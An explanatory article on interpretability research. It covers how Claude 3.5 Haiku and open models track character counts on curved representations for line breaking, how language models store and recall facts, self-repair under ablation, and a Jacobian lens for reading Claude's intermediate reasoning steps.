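On one circle, counts that differ by 10 look almost the same. In six dimensions they are easy to tell apart, and for counts more than 10 apart the dot product never exceeds 0.24. But the dot product no longer falls steadily with distance. It drops below zero, rises and drops again. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern, which they call ringing, in Haiku's curve too. Ringing is a form of interference, and some of it is unavoidable when many values share few dimensions. Faster circles would separate neighbours further but bring distant parts of the curve closer together.

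The example simplifies what the model does. It treats 150 as a neighbour of 1, which makes no sense for lines of text, and Haiku's count is less precise than the spacing suggests. Probes that predict the exact count after the second layer are typically off by about five characters.

### Features as tiles

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the character count through sparse features. Their dictionary of 10 million features came from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers. Ten of these features respond to the character count, each over its own range. At the word "called" in the aluminum example, a feature that covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and one that covers 45 to 65 are both active. The ranges widen as the count grows.

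The ten features work similarly to place cells in the brains of mammals. Each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular area, and the areas overlap, so the cells together indicate where the animal is. Each feature likewise covers part of the curve. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the position between them. A reconstruction from these ten features alone closely follows the whole curve of 150 averages, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

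### Several heads build the curve

An attention head outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to, with weights that sum to 1. One head could count the characters in a line by giving all its attention to the last newline at first, and then a share of, say, 0.05 to each token after it. If each token contributes its length times its share, the output is 2.1 after 42 characters. But this head runs out of attention after 20 tokens, and its output moves only along a straight line.

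Haiku instead uses several heads that specialise in different parts of the line. Gurnee and colleagues describe one in the first layer that attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight. While the head attends to the newline, it pushes the character count towards 5–20 and away from 30–80. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must have at least about eight tokens, so the head pushes the count towards 40. It then lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

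The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of these outputs follows a curve. Suppose one head moves the total from (0, 0) to (1, 0) over the first 20 characters and then stops, while another moves it from (1, 0) to (1, 1) over the next 20. The total's path then has a corner at (1, 0). With more heads and overlapping ranges, the corners become a curve.

Five attention heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (a perfect prediction would score 1). Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97, because those in the second layer also use the first layer's estimate and refine it. The computation is distributed, since no head has the full count and each adds a correction to the others. This account leaves out the MLP layers, which affect the count about a quarter as much as the attention heads do.

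### Turning one curve to meet another

The model stores the line width at the newline tokens, on a curve similar to the one for the count. It has to compare the width with the count to calculate how much space is left.

Attention heads can do this because they decide where to attend by comparing vectors. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's vector by another to get a key. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more the head attends to that token. If count and width were single numbers, the dot product would essentially multiply them. With a width of 50, it would be 2,100 at 42 characters and would keep growing after the line was full, so it wouldn't mark the boundary.

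When counts lie on curves, an attention head can use a rotation to shift them all by the same amount. In the three-circle example, rotating the circles by 19.2°, 57.6° and 96° moves every count forward by eight. The rotated vector for 42 equals the vector for 50, and their dot product rises from 0.46 to 1. The same rotation matches 72 with 80, so one head can detect that eight characters are left at any line width.

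Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that work this way and call them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, with a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) of only about 0.25. A boundary head's matrices raise the maximum similarity to almost 1 and shift the peak to counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. The ringing remains after the rotation, but it does little harm because attention strongly favours the largest dot product.

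One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left on a line, because its output can be similar with 5 and with 17 left. Haiku typically uses about three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, and each head's output changes most over a different range of characters left. The sum of their outputs forms a curve in two dimensions, along which the possible values are evenly spaced. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there would be others, because a single head cannot add much curvature to its input. They did not establish how the model arrives at one line width when earlier lines differ in length.

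### One straight boundary

Near its end, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word at right angles to each other, so a weighted sum can compare them. With the space left on the horizontal axis and the word's length on the vertical axis, the aluminum prompt is at (8, 9) and the tin prompt is at (8, 4). The word fits when the first number is at least as large as the second, so a straight line separates the words that fit from those that don't.

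Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text. It ranked a position that needed a newline above one that did not about 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model predicts the wrong next word, not because the boundary is in the wrong place. The model seems to use only its most likely next word. Its predictions at line ends do not look as if it adds up the probabilities of all words that are too long and moves them to the newline. Words made of several tokens must need another mechanism, which the study did not identify.

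### Interventions and a visual illusion

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this curve. When they removed the six dimensions that represent the character count at one early layer, predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing six random dimensions did not have this effect. In the aluminum prompt, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions, over three layers and the last two tokens, was enough to switch the newline prediction on or off. The same kind of replacement worked for the two dimensions that represent the space left on the line.

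These tests show that the model uses the count, but not that the proposed heads compute it in the proposed way. Better evidence for that comes from what the researchers call visual illusions. They found that in other texts, some of the counting heads attend to the string `@@`. In git diffs, which record changes to files, `@@` marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. This suggested that `@@` might also disturb the count in ordinary prose.

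When the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to the `@@`, and the newline prediction failed. The model also misjudged which of two lines was shorter when asked directly. The researchers tested 180 two-character strings at the same place. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from 0.79, but a few had a large effect, and most of those are code or delimiters, such as `>>`, `}}` and `||`. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

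In terms of Shi and colleagues' six levels, the account predicted this result, which nobody had used to build the account. But the result tests only one component. Nobody has used the whole account to replace the model's own computation, as Nanda and colleagues did with five cosines for modular addition.

### Many features or one curve

Both the feature description and the geometric description of the count are accurate, apart from small reconstruction errors, but the geometric one makes boundary heads simpler to describe. If ten features tile the count and ten tile the width, describing one boundary head through features takes up to 100 interaction strengths, one for each pair, and describing three takes up to 300. In the geometric description, each head is a rotation with an offset. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the needless complexity of an interpretation that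 stops at the features.

The features nonetheless made the discovery possible. The researchers first tried to find the mechanism using only probes and patching, but made little progress. They looked for a single number represented along a straight line, did not expect the width to be stored only at newlines, and trained probes for mixtures of quantities that the model represents separately. An attribution graph then showed which features mattered. Even then, the text examples that activated these features suggested only a vague connection to newlines, and the features' roles became clear only on synthetic text with known counts.

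The curve also has limitations. A researcher must already know which quantity to average over to draw it, which is simple for characters in a line but hard for most of what a language model represents. Gurnee and colleagues had no geometric description of how the model chooses the word "aluminum" and relied on features. Averaging over all line widths also hides differences between features. Three of the features respond to roughly the same range of counts, but one responds more strongly in long lines and another responds mainly near the boundary.

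A list of features doesn't show which ones belong together. A dictionary has no feature for "character count", only features for ranges of it, and the list doesn't put those ranges in order. The number of features may also depend on the tool. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on points from a circle could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more and more features, possibly instead of learning rarer features elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, so this does not seem to have happened with the character count.

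Sparse autoencoders capture other curves less well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and examined quantities such as years, temperatures and colours. A curve that lies in three dimensions could in principle need only about three features, all used together for every value, but the autoencoders spread each curve over considerably more. These features covered overlapping parts of the curve and partly duplicated one another. For years, many features responded to the last digit and others to the decade. This may help explain why turning up a single feature often steers a model poorly, since it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

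Bhalla and colleagues also tried to work out which features belong to the same curve without knowing in advance what quantity the curve represents. Comparing the features' directions did not help, because features for distant parts of a curve can point in different directions. They did better by estimating which pairs of features tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracks the uncertainty of scientific measurements. They consider the method an unreliable workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

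### The same structure in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on it. In 2026 several groups looked for the mechanism in open models. The broadest comparison, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), used 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, and how well a linear probe read the count at the best layer.

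| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance of the averages in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size does not explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains. A probe reads the count about equally well from both Pythia models, but the larger one predicts nearly twice as many newlines, so models that store a value equally well can still differ in how they use it.

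In the models that do the task well, the averages again form a smooth curve, and in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B sparse features tile it. Automatically generated labels for these features often missed that they track position. The count was easiest to read at layers 3 to 18, rather than in the first two as in Haiku, and three dimensions held nearly all the variance, compared with six in Haiku. These differences may come partly from the set-up. Every line had the same width, so the characters so far and the characters left always added up to about 150, and a probe could not separate the two.

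*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found a closer match in a different task, in which Llama 3.1 70B writes sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer respond over overlapping ranges as the end of the sentence approaches. When the model has to infer a length from earlier strings of random characters, the heads compare a curve for the target length with a curve for the current position, and the similarities show the same ringing as in Haiku. For two of the heads, the curves match best where position and target are about equal, and the third responds earlier.

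Dunefsky and colleagues used patching to confirm that the model stores an inferred length at the closing delimiter of each string. After they copied these activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. They then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence, and found the ends of tweets, DNA sequences, cells in text tables and lines of haiku. They picked these examples by hand and did not test them by intervention, so it is less certain how widely the model relies on the heads.

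Not everything that has an order shows this pattern. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) tests bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. For table columns, a single dimension accounted for over 90% of the variance of the averages. Indentation needed two or three dimensions, and number size needed four or five with no clear order. The paper also reports a clean result for bracket depth, but in its example the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so the main dimension may only separate text outside all brackets from text inside some.

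The models also differed in how strongly their heads rearrange these values. On a scale where 0 means a head keeps the relative distances between values, the highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen and at most 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's heads kept the indentation levels in order, as boundary heads do with counts. Qwen's heads rearranged number sizes almost as strongly but did not keep them in order, so strong rearrangement alone is not a sign of this mechanism. Bassi and Tomar tested only whether a probe could still read the values, not whether the models use them.

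In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving the curve would improve line breaking. In Llama 3.1 8B, three dimensions at layer 5 represent the character count as a helix, and removing them makes the model break lines in the wrong places. The model normally misses the right place by 13.5 characters on average. They used correctly wrapped text to train a small add-on, but only to move the activations closer to an ideal helix. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, even though this training did not reward correct predictions of line breaks. Ordinary training to predict the line breaks reduced the error to 4.6.

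A further test complicates this apparently strong support for the geometric account. When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Ordinary training helped more, although it had hardly changed the helix, so most of the improvement must lie outside the helix. In a parallel experiment on month arithmetic, the researchers trained the circles for the two numbers being added, but most of the gain was in other directions, which mainly encoded the sum. Training towards an ideal curve therefore seems to also improve later steps that the curve doesn't describe.

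## Recalling facts

Most facts lack the order that lets a curve describe character counts briefly. Knowing which sport one athlete plays, for example, hardly helps in guessing another's. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work out neuron by neuron how a language model recalls athletes' sports, but reported that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal".

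### From a whole model to five layers

The team studied the open model Pythia 2.8B. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The task needs a nonlinear step because athletes share names. The model has to produce "basketball" for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but not for everyone called Michael or Duncan.

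A Google DeepMind team found three stages in how a language model recalls an athlete's sport. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the athlete's name at its last token. MLP layers then look up the athlete's sport at that token, and later attention heads, mainly one in layer 16, copy the sport to the end of the prompt. The team simplified these stages one after another and measured how often the model still gave the right sport.

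| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original (100% because of how the team chose the athletes) | 100% |
| A linear readout, built from the weights of the layer-16 head, replaces everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| The same readout, applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Also without the text before the name and without attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
| Two-token names only, each entered as a first-name vector plus a last-name vector | 86% |

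The last version consists of MLP layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons. It is 86% accurate, and guessing would be right about a third of the time, so these five layers do most of the lookup. But the 86% only measures how well the team isolated the computation, not how much of it they could explain.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The simplest hypothesis was a form of computation in superposition. Each neuron would compute an AND of first and last name for several athletes, and each athlete would activate several neurons, whose combined outputs would indicate the right sport. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to the name Tim Jordan, but such errors would mostly average out.

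Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed. If every neuron worked directly from the name, the five layers could work in parallel. But performance dropped when the team cut the connections between layers, especially those from layer 2. This is weak evidence by itself, because layer 2 might change every name in the same fixed way and later layers might rely on that change.

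The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete. The team tested this by ablating neurons one at a time and measuring the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact hardly predicted its effect on another, except between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games.

The last prediction was that the neurons that write the sport directly compute the AND of first and last name themselves. To test it, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than the name's two parts explain. They took its activation for Michael Jordan, subtracted its average activations for other Michaels and for other Jordans, and added its average for everyone else. An AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while a neuron that just adds contributions from the two names gives 0. The neurons' own nonlinear functions accounted for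 a median of only about 23% of the effect, so earlier layers must have computed much of it. The team warns that this test involved many subjective choices.

Under the other hypothesis, "hash and lookup", early layers would turn each name into an almost random code, nearly perpendicular to the code of every other name, and later layers would look up the codes. If a name is just the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, a neuron that is active for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must also be active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. Scrambling the names would solve this problem, which is the same one that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku use lookup table features when it adds numbers.

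A linear probe for the sport was right about 50% of the time on the name vectors alone, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. This is evidence against pure hashing, under which the sport would be unreadable in the early layers and then appear suddenly. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, although pure hashing would treat them alike.

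Some evidence supported a weaker version, in which early layers both scramble names and add some information about the sport. On a scale where 0 means that a layer preserves the sums of name vectors and 1 means that it destroys them completely, most layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. Layers with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training apparently encouraged the scrambling. However, the team found this weaker version extremely hard to refute.

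At least one neuron, in layer 5, did have a partial meaning. It responded more strongly to a baseball player than to another athlete about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it was also active on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links" on Wikipedia.

### When there is nothing to generalise

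Google DeepMind argues that the failure may come from the task. In pure memorisation, earlier examples help with a new one only by showing how common each answer is. A feature that many athletes share, such as "first name is George", therefore doesn't help find the sport, while a feature that does help, such as "is Michael Jordan", applies to only one athlete. Any useful intermediate step must combine features of individual athletes, and there is no reason to expect such a combination to match a human concept.

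In a made-up example, six neurons store which sport each of six athletes plays. Each neuron is active for three athletes and adds or subtracts one point. A positive total means baseball, and a negative total means basketball.

| Neuron | George Brett | Aaron Judge | Babe Ruth | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
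| 3 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All six totals are right, although every neuron pushes one of its three athletes towards the wrong sport. The only accurate description of neuron 1 is that it is active for Brett, Judge and Jordan, who have nothing relevant in common.

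On a finite set of inputs, each neuron in any network is exactly a lookup table, and the output is a sum of these tables. In an image classifier, a neuron's table may also have a better description, such as "vertical edge on the left". The team argues that in pure memorisation the table is the only description, so nobody can break the computation down into understandable steps. A list of the sports of 1,500 athletes fits into about 300 bytes, but it doesn't explain how 50,000 neurons produce those answers.

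The argument does not rule out an understandable pattern in how the tables combine. The neurons might, for example, act as many weak, independent predictors, as in the table above. The team had no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, because each one they refuted had many close variants. There were also far more neurons than athletes, so many explanations could fit the data.

Rules of thumb make memorisation easier to understand. In the table, surnames of up to five letters belong to baseball players, except for James. One neuron that detects short surnames and another that recognises LeBron James could replace all six neurons, and both would have obvious meanings. This rule is a coincidence and would not help with other athletes, but many real tasks have useful rules. For example, most English nouns form their plural with "s", so a model can learn that rule and memorise exceptions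 such as "children". Researchers could then hope to find a feature for the rule, but the exceptions would remain a lookup table.

The athlete task falls somewhere in between, since the probe scored 50% on name vectors alone, which means that names carry some information about the sport. The arithmetic heuristics are much closer to rules, because "result ends in 8" applies to a tenth of all problems.

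### Layers built to store facts

Researchers can also fully understand a method of storing facts without being able to interpret its neurons. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) shows how to set the weights of an MLP layer so that it stores any chosen set of facts. Each fact pairs an input vector, such as one for France, with an output vector, such as one for Paris. The neurons turn the input into a short code, and a final set of weights expands the code into a vector that matches the right answer better than it matches any other answer.

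The recipe sets some weights at random and finds others by solving linear equations that cover all the facts at once. A weight found this way can depend on every fact, so there is no reason to expect a single neuron to mean anything.

The codes can be short because picking one answer out of a million takes only about 20 bits. If the output vectors are well spread out, the number of parameters needed to store F facts grows as F log F, and no method can achieve slower growth. The constructed layers need 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than an earlier construction. Layers that learn the same facts by ordinary training need about 20 times fewer parameters than the constructed layers.

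In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues replaced a trained fact-storing layer in one-layer transformers with another that held different facts. The model immediately produced the new facts, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. But the researchers had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of the attention layer to prevent the transformer from storing facts elsewhere. An ordinary language model isn't forced to keep its facts in one replaceable layer.

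A later construction by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, works much like the six-neuron table. Each fact adds its own answer to the neurons that its name activates. Brett activates three neurons, so his own fact contributes +3 to his total. The other athletes who share those neurons contribute −2, which leaves +1. Garcia and colleagues call these two parts signal and cross-talk. With F facts, m neurons and vectors of d entries, they prove that the gap between the right answer and its closest rival is at least about

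1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where C is a constant. The number of facts can therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of weights. The gap also has to be clearly above zero, because attention passes on a slightly noisy version of the name.

They also prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP layer is exactly equivalent to a memory of this type. The layer's output is a weighted sum of its outputs on stored examples, with weights that depend on how similar each example is to the current input. Like the lookup tables, this description fits layers that generalise, so it isn't evidence that a particular language model memorised its facts this way.

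### How the answers add up

The lookup makes many facts about a subject available at its last token. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how the same Pythia model then produces the one fact that a prompt asks for. For "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they describe four mechanisms that each raise the score of "Italy":

- subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise facts about it, such as Italy and Rome;
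- relation heads attend to "country of" and raise many countries, such as Italy and Spain;
- mixed heads attend to both and have both effects;
- MLP layers at the last token raise many countries.

Suppose the subject heads add 2 points each to Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 points each to Italy and Spain. Neither group alone puts Italy ahead of both Rome and Spain, but together they give Italy 4 points and the other two 2 each, which makes Italy about seven times as probable as either.

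Chughtai and colleagues compare recalling a fact to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only when both circuits add their point, so neither circuit has to test for divisibility by 6 itself.

The heads seem to work separately. Some subject heads raise the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks which country he comes from. The outputs of relation heads hardly change with the subject, and patching the top few of these heads did not reduce performance on average. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

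The choice of measurement can also hide a mechanism. A researcher who measured only the score of "Italy" minus the score of "Spain" would miss most of what the relation heads and the MLP layers do, because they raise both scores. Chughtai and colleagues point out that an earlier study of how a model chooses between two names in a sentence had the same problem. It explained how the model picks the right name, but not how the model determines that the answer should be a name.

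Unlike the lookup neurons, these heads have functions that a person can state. But the evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, and a prompt qualified if the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. The account also assumes the lookup without explaining it, so it doesn't resolve what Google DeepMind left unexplained.

### More than one path to a fact

The five MLP layers in Pythia were a single block. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a model needs to recall each fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

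Their method has two steps. They first find the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. They copy the name's activations from that layer into all later layers and check that the model still answers "German". They then look for layers they can skip. At the skipped layers, they insert activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer remains "German", the model did not need those layers to recall the fact. Starting from the initial token vectors, the search always makes the longest jump that works. In one example, jumping to layer 5 changes the answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 preserves "German".

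They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end early, to see whether deeper layers could do the same job.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer where the main path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
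| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The lengths count the initial token vectors as a layer. So for most facts, several layers have to process the name, but a different, longer sequence of layers can replace them. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of the main path also worked with the later part of the alternative one. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where other methods locate it. Perhaps an edit can succeed at any step that the fact has to pass through.

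The final activations of the main path do not always contain all the information the model needs to answer correctly. When the researchers gave later layers only these activations and replaced all earlier ones, Llama answered incorrectly in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later tokens apparently also use information from the name's intermediate layers.

The search was not exhaustive, so there may be more paths than it found. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the last valid activations instead of those for Bill Gates, Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9, although their length hardly changed. The experiments show that these layers can produce the fact when researchers intervene, but not whether the models ever use the alternative paths in normal operation.

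### What ablation misses

Redundancy makes ablation results harder to interpret, because other parts of the model can make up for the one removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts, removing a layer lowered the right answer's score by less than the layer had directly added, even though later parts that depend on it could fail too. In one example, when attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. Nobody had trained the model to cope with missing parts, for example by randomly switching some off.

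Rushing and Nanda (2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*) found the same effect in ordinary text for single attention heads in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes removing a head raised the score.

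Part of this repair comes from rescaling and needs no backup. Before producing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model scales everything else up. Suppose the right answer's score is 10 points, 0.5 of them from the head, and the scaling rises by 2%. The remaining 9.5 points become 9.69, so the ablation lowers the score by 0.31 points instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier layers wrote, and have less to cancel once the head is gone.

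Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They suggest that later parts of the model act as fixed counterweights. Suppose a later neuron always subtracts 60% of a head's signal. If the head adds 0.5 points, the neuron removes 0.3, so the net contribution is 0.2. Ablating the head therefore removes only 0.2 points, although the neuron follows the same rule as before. In four models judging factual statements, 68 of 81 later components responded linearly to the signal, as this explanation predicts. A fixed counterweight fits the cancelling neurons well, but it does not obviously explain the rescaling of the whole stream.

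Ablating parts one at a time can miss a mechanism that has a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main circuit first and then measures which remaining parts have become important. In several model architectures, this revealed backup components that had seemed to matter little while the main circuit was intact.

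## Silent multi-step reasoning in Claude

Answering a question often takes more than one step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so if the model identifies the animal, it must hold the result in its residual stream. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude holds many such intermediate results in a form close to words, and that replacing one often changes the answer to match. But these wordlike contents make up only a small part of the stream, and much of what Claude does hardly depends on them.

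Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They compare the wordlike contents to a "global workspace", neuroscientists' term for a small shared store that many otherwise separate processes in the brain can read. The theory behind the term concerns consciousness, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the results do not show whether Claude is conscious.

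### The Jacobian lens

A transformer ends its computation by multiplying the residual stream by an unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to the stream at an earlier layer. This produces a readable list of tokens, but the method assumes that the earlier layer uses the same directions as the last one. That assumption becomes less accurate further from the output.

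The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the difference. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each entry of the final stream would change if an entry of the earlier stream changed slightly. The method has four steps:

1. Take 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. For each position t, compute the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final stream at that position and every later one.
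2. Average these Jacobians over positions and prompts, which gives one matrix J_ℓ for the layer.
3. Multiply the activation of interest by J_ℓ, rescale it as the model normally would, and multiply by W_U.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read off the top ones.

In symbols:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], averaged over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Suppose the stream has two entries and the output direction for "spider" is (0, 1), but a middle layer represents spiders as (1, 0). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of zero. Now suppose a small increase in the first entry at this layer raises the second entry at the end by 0.9 times as much in one prompt and 0.1 times as much in another. The average is 0.5, so the J-lens gives "spider" a score of 0.5 before rescaling. Effects of +0.6 in one context and −0.6 in another would average to zero. Averaging therefore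 keeps directions that generally make the model more likely to say a word, now or later, and discards effects specific to one context.

Another method, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. On a prompt with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from the middle layers onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write. A map trained to predict later activations also learns what later layers will typically compute from the current ones, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change and so captures little of that further processing.

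### From a list of words to the J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. These directions are the J-lens vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of the vectors can usually produce any activation at all. To pick out the wordlike part of an activation, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. They define the J-space as the set of all sums

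a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k,

where the v's are J-lens vectors for k different tokens, no strength a is negative, and k is usually at most 25.

The pentagon network shows why the limit on k matters. Any point in the plane is a non-negative combination of two neighbouring pentagon directions, so with k = 2 the definition includes the whole plane. With k = 1, it includes only the points on five rays. Like the union of those rays, the J-space is not a subspace, because adding two of its vectors can give a vector outside it.

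The J-space component of an activation is the closest such sum, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. The calculation resembles a sparse autoencoder's, but the directions come from the model's vocabulary, so each one already has a label.

### Replacing a step in the reasoning

The researchers tested whether Claude uses a word in the readout or whether the word merely accompanies the computation. They measured how strongly the stream pointed along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two strengths, and left everything else unchanged. For example, strengths of 3 and 0.2 would become 0.2 and 3. After the swap, Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

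The same method also changed Claude's plan for a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude normally ends its next line with "the coming fight", and "fight" appears in the J-lens readout before that line begins. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", Claude wrote "morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

On 50 two-step factual prompts, replacing the intermediate concept with another produced the answer matching the replacement in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But a model could pass this test without reasoning in two steps. Nanda gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general "Frenchness" direction with one for capitals and get Paris directly. Swapping the vector for France would then work only because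 it resembles the vector for Paris, and swapping either vector should be about equally effective at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which counts against this explanation. But when Nanda repeated the test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the prompts he examined.

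A useful intermediate result should also help answer different kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. Swaps failed most often where the original concept was only weakly active along its J-lens vector.

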